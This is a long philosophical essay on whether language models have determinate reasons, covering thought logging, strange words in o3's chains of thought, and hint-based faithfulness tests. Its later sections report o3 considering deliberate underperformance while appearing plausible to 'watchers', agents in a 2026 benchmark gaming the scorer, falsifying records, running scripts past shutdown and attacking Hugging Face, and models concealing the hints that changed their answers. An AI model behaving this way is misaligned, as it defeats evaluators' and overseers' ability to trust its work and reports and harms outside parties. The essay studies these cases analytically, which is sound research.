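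Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein's "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" applies several other theories of what it takes to have beliefs and desires to language models. Some of these theories concern how internal states are connected to the world, and others, like interpretationism, concern behaviour. So the case that models may have beliefs and desires doesn't rest only on how easily people talk about them that way.

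But a model could have attitudes that are indeterminate. The prediction about Lu also works if the model has beliefs only about text, such as how descriptions of history professors usually continue. Chalmers calls it a tricky question whether a model's attitudes are about words or also about the world. If attitudes depend only on patterns in behaviour, and two accounts fit that behaviour equally well, looking inside the network won't decide between them. Premise 2 avoids this problem by including internal organisation.

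Sometimes a simple test can break a proposed tie. To compare the two accounts of the lender's model, an experimenter could add a note to the prompt that this lender's officers ignore debts. The model should still refuse the applicant if it believes she can't afford the loan and wants to avoid bad loans, but it should stop refusing people because of their debts if it wants to write what one of these officers would write. It's much easier to imagine two accounts that are equally good on the evidence so far than to show that they would remain so after every such test, as Premise 3 requires.

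A model's attitudes could also be indeterminate because its behaviour is too unstable. Suppose it agrees that payments of 47.5% of income are too high when the question is worded one way, but disagrees when the wording changes. Chalmers compares this with what Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly doesn't. The problem here is that no interpretation is good enough, rather than that too many are, as in Quine's argument. The model might still have had a definite operative reason for this refusal, because the network performed a definite computation in producing it.

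### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

Someone could object that Quine's argument depended on the linguist being able to observe only behaviour. Researchers can read every weight and activation in a network, rerun it with a changed input, and alter its activations to see what happens. Chalmers proposes using this information to work out a system's attitudes, a project he calls propositional interpretability. It resembles Lewis's attempt to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from the physical facts, but it starts from the computational facts and any relevant facts about the environment.

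His long-term aim is thought logging, a separate system that would list an AI system's attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log contains the goal of winning the game, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A more advanced version, reason logging, would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one substantially helped to form it. Such a log would be very useful to the refused applicant, because if it linked a judgement about her debts to the refusal, and nothing about her district, it would show that the debts were the operative reason.

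A log has to record what the system represents and whether it treats that as true, as a goal or as something else. A list of the topics active in the network wouldn't be enough. Suppose researchers find activity related to both "district" and "refusal". The model might believe that lenders often refuse people from the applicant's district, or it might have the goal of refusing them itself. Chalmers draws the same distinction between believing that lenders often deny loans to a demographic group and wanting them to.

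To write such a log, researchers need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers describes two main principles. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. According to the use principle, its content depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to.

He cites an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues that used both principles. They trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained small classifiers to predict from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. The classifiers succeeded, which showed that the activations carried information about the board. When the researchers changed an activation from standing for a black tile to standing for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile. Since both principles support the same conclusion here, there is a good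 case that the network represents the tiles.

The principles sometimes support different interpretations. Researchers at Anthropic found a component in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. But pictures and descriptions of other bridges could also activate the component, which suggests that it represents something broader than the one bridge its effects point to. Someone writing a log would have to decide how much weight to give the component's causes and how much to give its effects.

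Chalmers admits we have nothing close to a complete theory of content. He thinks theories based on information work better for perception than for abstract ideas such as democracy, and that theories based on use often leave "many indeterminacies". He expects the whole project to take decades.

Reading the network may not be enough even with a complete theory, because on the most popular theories, content depends partly on a system's surroundings. Suppose an American lender and a Canadian lender run identical copies of a model, and each copy reads an application with an income of $4,000. The activations are the same, but one copy probably represents US dollars and the other Canadian dollars. The researcher can find out which country the lender is in, so the content isn't indeterminate.

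The loan example shows how much such a theory could leave open. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that is strong when an applicant's debts are large relative to income, and suppressing the pattern turns refusals into approvals. Past applicants with heavy debts were also more likely to default, and human officers were more likely to refuse them. The pattern might therefore represent heavy debts, likely default or likely refusal, and any of these would explain its effect on the decision.

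The researchers can separate these possibilities by testing the pattern in cases where they differ. An applicant with heavy debts is unlikely to default if her wealthy parents guarantee her payments. A loan officer is unlikely to refuse an applicant because of her debts if the lender's written policy ignores them. Such tests should eliminate most of the possibilities. The researchers still couldn't decide whether the pattern represents that her debts are too high for her income or that her income is too low for her debts. Those two descriptions agree in every possible case, so the choice is harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

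### Whether a log would reflect the interpreter's choices

According to the conference abstract, a thought log may not record facts about the system. If many incompatible sets of attitudes fit the system equally well, there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to record, and the log's entries would depend on choices the interpreter had already made. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or find stricter constraints that single out one interpretation.

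Part of this argument moves too quickly from underdetermination to indeterminacy. The abstract begins with the possibility that the evidence doesn't determine a system's attitudes, and ends with the possibility that no unique attitudes exist. The second follows from the first only if having an attitude is nothing more than fitting the interpreter's evidence. An interpretationist may accept that view of attitudes, but Chalmers doesn't have to. He places Davidson's approach among broadly behaviourist programmes that have fallen out of favour, and he draws on theories of content that aren't interpretationist. He can therefore reject interpretationism, which is the first of the abstract's two options.

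Even if we reject it, someone still has to decide how to weigh information against use, and it isn't obvious that there is a fact about which weighting is correct. Chalmers thinks that "belief" covers several related notions, and that disputes over which of them is really belief are partly verbal. He also suggests inventing new categories that suit AI systems better. So some of a log's entries would reflect decisions by the people who designed it, as the abstract claims.

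These decisions would affect how laboratories describe a reason in a log much more than which internal state they identify as the cause. Suppose two laboratories use different theories of content to log the same refusal. One describes the pattern that led to it as a judgement about debts, and the other as a judgement about affordability. They can still agree that this pattern led to the refusal and that nothing about the district did. Each could test that by altering the activations, whatever label it had chosen. Researchers sometimes find more than one circuit that seems to explain the same output, but that is a different problem from choosing what to call part of a circuit.

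### Reasons that don't fit our words

English may have no word for what a network responds to. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, discuss two ways AI systems might differ from us. An AI system's words or internal states might have contents that no human thought has (alien content), or they might get their contents from different kinds of facts than ours do (alien metasemantics). An abstract on the same questions, *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics*, describes much of its discussion as exploratory. Matti Eklund points out that the question of alien content is separate from whether AI systems really understand language.

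Alien metasemantics would be a problem for thought logging. Philosophers developed the principles of information and use mainly to explain how people and animals represent the world. If different principles applied to a network, a log based on the usual ones could be wrong throughout, even if researchers had measured every activation correctly.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that humans and machines have different concepts. They don't try to prove this, but they give some evidence from the chess program AlphaZero. Researchers extracted concepts from it that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. So people can learn at least some unfamiliar machine concepts.

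Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for such concepts. In one experiment, they had Google's Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a new word on pairs of its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The word was meant to capture what Gemma counts as a good answer. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for extremely "not good" ones. The word shifted the scores somewhat in the intended direction, but people would still have to study the answers to work out what Gemma's standard is.

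Suppose the lender's network refuses applicants because of a pattern that combines heavy debts, frequent changes of address and suspiciously round income figures. No English word covers exactly that combination. "Her debts are too high" and "Her finances look unstable" would both be partly right, and perhaps neither would be clearly the better summary, but there would still be a fact about what the network had responded to. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary language may be possible for any concept. Researchers gave a similar description of a component in Haiku's addition, which they said adds something near 36 to something near 60. Unfamiliar concepts make it hard to give a short and accurate reason, but they don't show that there was no operative reason.

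Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, makes a related point about chains of thought. She borrows the philosopher Leibniz's image of a thinking machine enlarged until we could walk around inside it. In a language model, she writes, we would see activations and circuits but no "sentence-shaped reason waiting there to be transcribed". In her view, a chain of thought is the sentence-shaped thing a model produces when asked to make its behaviour intelligible.

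This is a good reason not to think of a stated reason as a transcript. But a sentence can be true of something that contains no sentences. A map can show that the church is north of the river without those words printed on it, and someone who describes the map can get this right or wrong. Chalmers also says that a system can have propositional attitudes without representing them in an internal language.

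One of Šekrst's own examples supports this. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its computation passes through a representation of Texas before reaching "Austin". If asked for its reasoning, the model could write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Šekrst says this explanation would match the computation, so she accepts that an English sentence can correctly describe what a network did.

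She adds that nothing in the model reads the internal computation to write the explanation. The explanation would match the computation only because the same training had shaped both. If so, the explanation would be true but would not depend on the state it described, so it would not be a report. But the published trace shows how Haiku reached "Austin", not how it would write an explanation. To write "Texas", the network presumably has to represent Texas in some way, and an experiment could test whether it uses the same components as when it answers without explaining.

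### Which indeterminacy survives

Indeterminacy of reference applies to a model's English as much as to anyone else's, because Quine's proxy functions would work on it too. Causal theorists of reference would disagree, and they could use Lederman and Mahowald's account to link the model's words to the things people used them for. The indeterminacy makes no practical difference to the applicant, since she could reinterpret her own words in the same way without changing what she does, including which bills she pays.

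The argument works much better against attitudes. There may be no fact about whether a model wanted to prevent a bad loan or to write a suitable letter, or whether it meant "so" to introduce a cause or a justification. Similarly, whether Haiku's explanation of its sum was a failed report or a successful justification depends on what the model was trying to do, if it was trying to do anything. If a model shows no stable pattern in how it clarifies or withdraws such explanations, and nothing inside the network supports one interpretation over the other, there may be no correct answer. Nobody has shown that any actual model meets these conditions, and showing it would take much more than finding two interpretations that fit a few transcripts.

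The indeterminacy arguments apply less strongly to the operative reason. If the applicant's debts led to the refusal and her district didn't, the network would have responded differently to a change in her debts than to a change in her district, and the activations associated with each would have played different parts in the decision. This is true whether or not the model has beliefs. How finely we can describe the reason is still an open question. There may be no fact about whether the network responded to high debts or to low income relative to debts, and several English summaries of an unfamiliar pattern may be equally good. Sometimes there is no single reason because the debts and the district both contributed to the decision, and an accurate answer would then name both.

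If an applicant asks whether paying off her debts would have changed the decision, her question therefore has an answer, though there may be no answer to whether the model was trying to tell her.

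## Two cases from real reasoning records: unfamiliar words and disputed motives

Real models don't always write as clearly as the lender's model, which explained its refusal in plain English. In 2025, people reading the chains of thought of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, found words they couldn't interpret from ordinary English. In 2026, investigators read the reasoning of OpenAI agents that had attacked another company. Most of the words were clear, but the investigators had trouble establishing the agents' motives.

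### The words in o3's reasoning

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a record in which o3 considers making poor predictions on purpose and writes, "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." A reader can guess roughly who the watchers are. Another passage, whose meaning nobody can guess, strings together "vantage", "illusions", "parted", "overshadow" and "marinade", and then repeats several such words more than ten times.

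Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published many reasoning records in a September 2025 paper on training o3 not to scheme. They found the oddest words by comparing how often words appeared in o3's reasoning and in ordinary web text. By one later reading of the paper's charts, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text when o3 answered GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A word with that ratio can still be fairly uncommon. If it appeared once in every 10 million words of web text, 60,000 times as often would be six in every thousand. The odd words were more common on the science questions than in the tests for scheming, which counts against the idea that o3 used them mainly to hide misconduct.

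This method finds words that appear too often, but it can miss an ordinary word used with a new meaning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for such words by hand. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's story. They studied o3 during a period of reward training that came before any safety training. Early in this period, the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it wrote them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to whoever or whatever was checking its work.

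Some of the stranger words also make sense in places. In one record, o3 wrote that something "overshadows user instruction because developer-level instructions outrank user instructions", where we would write "overrides". It introduced a warning in its test materials with "They disclaim", where "They state" would fit. In an example from OpenAI, the model wrote that monitors "can inspect vantage of conversation", which probably means the record of it. Collecting these substitutions amounts to writing a small translation manual, in Quine's sense, from o3's English into ours.

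### Private terms, filler or drift

The manual is worth writing only if the words have stable meanings. 1a3orn describes how words might acquire such meanings. A model could use an ordinary word in a slightly special sense and, if that helps, then use it in stranger ways. If o3 reasons with these words, their frequencies should follow the same regular pattern as those of words in human languages, and deleting them should make its answers much worse.

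The words might instead be filler. Reward training makes everything a model did in a successful attempt slightly more likely, including any accidental stumbling. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few games in red socks and then always wears them. If the words are filler, deleting them should make little or no difference. Their repetition supports this explanation. In one set of records, 100 of the 114 occurrences of "marinade" are in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". But a fixed phrase can have a meaning that its words don't reveal, as "by and large" does, so the count doesn't prove that the phrase is meaningless.

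A word can also be useful without meaning anything. 1a3orn suggests that a run of nonsense might push old, unproductive reasoning further back in the text and let the model start afresh, which would be a case of the working reading. In one record, o3 keeps repeating "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", writes that it is going insane, and then turns to the question. Adele Lopez, commenting on 1a3orn's essay, said that chanting "math math math" helps her get into the right frame of mind.

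The third proposal is that the words drifted. Nothing in reward training holds a word to its dictionary meaning, so its use may shift over time, as the abbreviations in someone's private notes do. This best fits "watchers", whose ordinary meaning is still visible in its new use. But drift is a claim about how the words came to be used this way, and it could have produced either private terms or filler.

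An informal observation seems to favour the filler interpretation. Someone asked o3 for a sudoku puzzle and scattered "disclaim", "marinade" and "illusions" through the request. The model ignored them, but when the same person used words such as "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer" instead, o3 remarked on them in its reasoning. A second person got a weaker result with the same "glitch" prompt, and when they tried near-synonyms such as "renounce" and "sauce", o3 briefly misread them as a request to leave out references. These were only a few runs, and users see a summary of o3's reasoning, so the model may have noticed more than the summary showed.

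The main objection is that o3 could treat "disclaim" as noise in a user's prompt and still use it in its own reasoning. A secretary who uses a squiggle for "because" in her shorthand would still ignore the same squiggle in a customer's letter. Removing the words from the reasoning itself would provide stronger evidence, but o3's weights aren't public. Outsiders can study OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but it doesn't share the vocabulary.

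### The dispute over what causes the drift

In 2026, participants in online forums argued over whether reward training produces this sort of drift by default. One side, which included a co-author of the 2025 paper, thought it does unless developers take steps to prevent it. They pointed out that o3's terms had changed meaning before its safety training. The long repetitions mostly appeared afterwards, when OpenAI trained the model on examples of reasoning, so the earlier drift wasn't just a side effect of the repetitions. They also cited DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason mainly through reward, and whose reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. When DeepSeek made R1, it added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The same side cited researchers at Meta, who reported that gibberish can increase late in training, once some attempts containing it have succeeded.

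Their opponents thought that legibility depends on details of each model's training and that o3 is unusual. They had read reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and other model families and found it much closer to ordinary English, even in models more capable than o3. They didn't count GPT-5's similar vocabulary as separate evidence, because OpenAI had probably trained it partly on o3's reasoning. They also questioned whether strange-looking text is more efficient. DeepSeek V3.2 shortens animal names in logic puzzles, but "Dg" takes two tokens while "Dog" takes only one. One passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 with the full words. The model seems to have been imitating how people abbreviate.

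In the sharpest exchange, the objection was that no observation of a finished model could refute the default view, because an illegible model is counted as support and a legible one is taken to show only that its developers intervened. This objection seems right. An experiment could still test the view by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and giving only one an incentive to write readably. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the OpenAI findings show that drift happened in o3, but not that it is the default.

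The evidence from later models is mixed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that contain "illusions" and "marinade". Apollo found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, although the foreign words often made sense in context. Two published samples from GPT-5.2 contain none of o3's special words. People also disagree about other companies' models. One researcher, commenting on 1a3orn's essay, listed DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 4 among those with strange reasoning, but some participants in the 2026 dispute found R1 quite readable.

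### Whether there is a fact about what o3's words mean

Most of the doubt about o3's words comes from a lack of evidence. OpenAI could delete "marinade" and rerun the model to investigate whether the word contributes to the answers. Whether "watchers" covers a grading program as well as a person depends on how the model would use the word in other situations, which OpenAI could also test.

"Redwood" is a harder example. According to OpenAI, the model wrote this name more often than "OpenAI" in five sets of tests, and in one of them it appeared about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens. METR had noticed GPT-5 attributing its tests to Redwood Research, a real AI safety organisation that hadn't written them. Perhaps the models were wrong about who was testing them. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya observe that "Redwood" seems to stand for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, so the models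 may have been right and used the name loosely. As in Davidson's emerald example, the choice is between a false belief and an unusual meaning. The principle of charity favours the loose meaning, since it makes the models right more often. Further records could overturn that interpretation. For example, if a model regularly wondered whether a test came from Redwood or from Apollo, it would be using "Redwood" as the name of one organisation.

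While a word's meaning is changing, there may be no fact about what it means in some uses. In one of the five sets of tests, the model plays a game for points, so "scoreboard" could refer to the game's score or to a grader outside the game. Halfway through training, there may be nothing in the model that favours either meaning. Something similar must have happened while "holy day" was turning into "holiday", when some speakers probably had no definite view about whether a holiday had to be religious. This indeterminacy is real, but it affects only borderline uses.

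These translations also affect measurements. OpenAI used a model to judge which chains of thought contained metagaming, and the result depends partly on what "scoreboard" refers to. The critique *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* returns to the published transcripts in which metagaming "supposedly" occurred.

Even a correct translation may not reveal a motive. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say one can't read the reason for o3's misaligned actions directly from its chain of thought. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, misbehavior fell from 95.2% of samples near the end of reward training to 0.7% by release, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned either to be honest for good reasons or not to write about oversight, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which.

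### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym when about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages without permission. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

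Their judgement makes sense once we know what the agents believed. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into a target program in a specified way. Many of the tasks were impossible, but within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in. After reading a paper about the benchmark, they came to believe that a scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had got its flag by other means. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag without breaking in. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, but as the agents saw it, they already had the answers and lacked a way to get them accepted.

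The investigators worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included full chains of thought. To study motive, they had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
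| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The gap between 97 and 89 is small, so the judgement rests more on a further classification of each agent's primary motive. That motive was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records of attempts for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to separate. A record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution, and might also show how the scorer had treated one. The agent that later coordinated much of the attack reasoned that it "could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", and that even failed attempts might contain new ideas. This sounds more like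 a search for solutions than an interest in the scorer.

The agents' earlier behaviour supports the investigators' reading. By the day before the attack escalated, most of the agents' messages were about ways to trick the scorer. Some agents had also left scripts running so that, after they submitted their work and shut down, the others would receive information about the scorer. This put their own tasks at risk and didn't benefit them, which is hard to explain unless information about the scorer mattered to them. However, it doesn't show what they hoped to find at Hugging Face.

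The agents probably didn't write their reasoning to mislead the scorer. They tried hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, and one of them wondered whether its thoughts were being logged at all. This counts against one form of the presentation reading, but it doesn't rule out justification. More than 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack, and many took up a role without much deliberation. An agent might have joined because the others had, and then written down the reason everyone was giving.

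### How confident the investigators were

Wijk and colleagues wrote cautiously that the attack "seemed" to have this motive, and said they hadn't had time to inspect the classifications in detail. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) called learning about the scorer the most common reason in the agents' reasoning, a weaker claim than calling it the main motive for the attack.

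The investigators worried less about missing records than about their analysis. They estimated that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. But they had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors they didn't catch for some time. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could make that agent's conduct seem more innocent than it was. Charitable interpretation may have led it to accept the agent's own account. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

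For most individual agents, the doubt about motive comes from a lack of evidence. One could offer an agent a choice between a file that explains the scorer and a file of solutions, and see which it opens. But the investigators couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) propose a related test for whether a model is seeking reward in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They describe a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program had learned to run to the right. Its behaviour in training was consistent with either goal, reaching the coin or running right, but moving the coin would distinguish them.

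Some agents may not have been after the scorer or the solutions in particular. The investigators found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. Someone who searches a stranger's desk for anything useful has a definite motive, even if there's no answer to whether he was looking for a key or a letter.

The motive of the attack as a whole may be less determinate. Suppose 60 of 100 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, but the few who organised the attack mainly wanted solutions. The attack's motive would then depend on whether we went by the majority or by the organisers. More transcripts would show what each agent wanted, but not which group to go by.

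## What changing the prompt or the reasoning text can show

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to work from existing records. A researcher who can rerun a model can change the prompt or the reasoning text and see whether the answer or the stated reason changes too. The three main methods are planting a hint in the prompt, cutting or altering the reasoning text, and checking whether a stated reason predicts the model's answer to a changed question. Each tests some of the predictions that separate the five readings (report, justification, working, imitation and presentation).

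### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the first design in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several solved multiple-choice questions before the real one, and rearranged the options so that the correct answer to every example had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the real question. According to Barez and colleagues, the rearrangement reduced accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. The explanations instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

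Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed the test further in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text says that the model used the hint.

The third step gives the researcher good evidence of what led to the answer, which the lender's record didn't contain. Anthropic's examples of the hints include a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, an answer hidden in fake metadata, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. When it had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. The Decoder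 gives lower figures for the more troubling kinds of hint, 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% for DeepSeek-R1.

If the reasoning text were a complete report, it should mention the hint whenever the hint changed the answer. A justification would support the hinted option with whatever facts the question offers. Omitting a hint that changed the answer is therefore evidence for justification and against report. But the omission also fits imitation, because a student who had seen the answer key would still write out a solution in the usual way, and presentation, because admitting to unauthorized access would look bad.

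Results for newer models vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to twelve models with public weights. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that had changed their answers. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence internally and suppress it in their outputs. That would be presentation, but the gap could also arise because final answers are much shorter than the reasoning and leave out most of it.

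Whether a text acknowledges a hint is a matter of interpretation. Young scored the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In an informal rerun of Chen and colleagues' test, posted on an online forum in 2026, two Claude models judged the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, and the older model rated the reasoning much less faithful than the newer one did.

That rerun covered thirty models. Anthropic had reported that some recent Claude models hardly used such hints any more, which made the test uninformative. The rerun found that all thirty still followed some hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them, but outsiders can read only a summary of those models' reasoning.

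In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) instead counted every trial, whether or not the hint changed the answer. Eleven models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta asked them afterward whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. He concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them. That conclusion is too strong, because the hint was still in the conversation when he asked, so a model could answer correctly by rereading it. Models may also say yes too readily. When he told some of the models in advance to look for hints and report them, they reported hints in 68.2% of the questions that had none.

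### Why DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints but not helpful ones

A model's failure to mention a hint means little if the hint didn't affect its answer. This makes it harder to interpret a result from Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave the model 445 puzzles about the order of objects in a row and added a note, apparently from a developer, that the correct answer was A. The model mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 cases where it was wrong (94.6%), but in only 2 of the 146 where it was right (1.4%).

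R1 had solved 444 of the 445 puzzles without any hint. A helpful note therefore nearly always agreed with the answer R1 would have reached anyway, so an explanation that omitted the note could still be accurate. A harmful note contradicted R1's own solution, which gave it a disagreement to discuss. In one puzzle, R1 worked out that the raven was second from the right (option B). It then observed that the developer's note favoured A, suggested that it might have misunderstood the positions, and answered A.

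The harmful note changed R1's answer from the correct one to A in only 31 cases, and R1 mentioned the note in 30 of them. By Chen and colleagues' standard, which counts only changed answers, R1's rate is 97%, far above the 39% they found for the same model. The number of cases is small and the puzzles were easy, but the comparison shows how much these rates depend on the task and the hint.

However, the helpful notes did have some effect. For puzzles whose answer was A, R1 rechecked its work 62.3% of the time without a hint, but only 45.2% of the time with the note. Cornish and Rogers take this as evidence that its reasoning text is unfaithful. The drop does suggest that the note affected how much checking R1 wrote down, which R1 almost never mentioned in the text. But the reason R1 checked less may not be the reason it chose A, so an explanation could be right about the choice and still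 leave out why R1 checked less.

The forum rerun found a similar gap in all thirty models, even though it counted only answers that had changed to match the hint. In those cases a helpful hint had usually corrected a mistake, so when models didn't mention the hint, it can't always be because the hint had no effect. Perhaps a correct hint leads a model to a sound argument, which the model then gives as its reason. The argument would justify the answer and might also have helped produce it.

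### Whether silence about a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many components, so any readable account of it has to leave things out. An account that omits the hint may still be right about everything it includes.

Researchers ran a hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed it in every setting. They then replaced the text with three dots in many of the failed cases. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so the text had contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. A hint could also affect the answer partly by changing what the model wrote. These results count against the idea that the text was only a justification, but they are stronger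 evidence that the text influenced the answer than that it reported the model's reasons.

Another of their tests relies on repeated sampling. Suppose *n* samples switch to the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint. The chance that a random selection of *k* samples includes at least one mention is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With 20 samples and 2 mentions, the chance is 10% for one sample and 65% for eight. For the professor's hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 90% at 16 samples, while the other two models stayed below 50%. More samples hardly helped with hints in metadata or with black squares that marked an option.

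Zaman and Srivastava argue that if leaving out the hint were unfaithful, drawing more samples wouldn't reveal it. This seems wrong, because a model that usually composes justifications could still mention the hint occasionally. One such mention doesn't show that the other samples omitted the hint merely to be brief. A lack of space also doesn't explain all the omissions, since Chen and colleagues found that texts omitting the hint tended to be longer than texts that mentioned it.

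Barez and colleagues' four conditions for a faithful explanation help to locate the disagreement.

| Condition | What it requires | How a researcher could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the conclusion | Replace the step with its opposite and see whether the answer changes |
| Causal dependence | The conclusion results from the stated reasoning and not from something else | Plant another possible cause, or remove the reasoning |
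| Completeness | The text discloses every critical cause | Plant a cause and see whether the text mentions it |
| Soundness | The reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law | Check the argument itself |

Their example of causal dependence is a model working out the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. The prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". If the model copies the 32 but writes out the usual steps with no mention of the copying, those steps aren't the real reason for its answer.

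Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful text need not describe every internal computation, so both sides allow omissions. The question is whether a hint that reversed the answer counts as critical. It clearly does, because the model would have answered differently without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a text that omits the hint can still be a true partial report, but such a text can't be a complete explanation.

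In a brief reply, Barez and colleagues acknowledge the warning that hint tests can overstate the problem, but say that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. This is a good reason for a lender not to rely on the text, but it doesn't show whether the text is an incomplete report or a justification.

### Updating on a silence

We can use Bayes' rule to show how much this dispute matters. The rule lets us calculate how much an observation should change our confidence in a hypothesis, given how probable the observation would be if each hypothesis were true. The numbers in this example are invented.

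Suppose the lender's model approves an application. The lender then adds a note saying that the branch manager would refuse it. The model now refuses, and cites the applicant's debts without mentioning the note. Before the test, we thought report and justification equally likely. We also think that a model reporting its reasons would leave out a decisive note 30% of the time, and that a model composing justifications would leave it out 90% of the time. The probability of justification after the test is

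(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

Zaman and Srivastava would say that 30% is too low. If a truthful model would leave out the note 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53%, and we learn almost nothing from the silence. Both calculations use the same transcript from the hint test, but the test doesn't measure how often a truthful model would leave the note out.

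Now suppose we also consider presentation, and think that it too would produce silence 90% of the time. If justification was twice as likely as presentation before the test, it is still twice as likely afterwards, because the odds are 2 × 0.9 to 1 × 0.9. Even a thousand more silences would not change that ratio, although they would make report less and less likely.

To separate presentation from justification, we need an observation that is more likely under one than the other. For example, we could tell the model that a regulator will read the file. Suppose its stated reason would change 60% of the time under presentation and 10% of the time under justification. If the reason changes, the odds of justification to presentation go from two to one to 2 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.6, or one to three, so presentation is now the more likely explanation.

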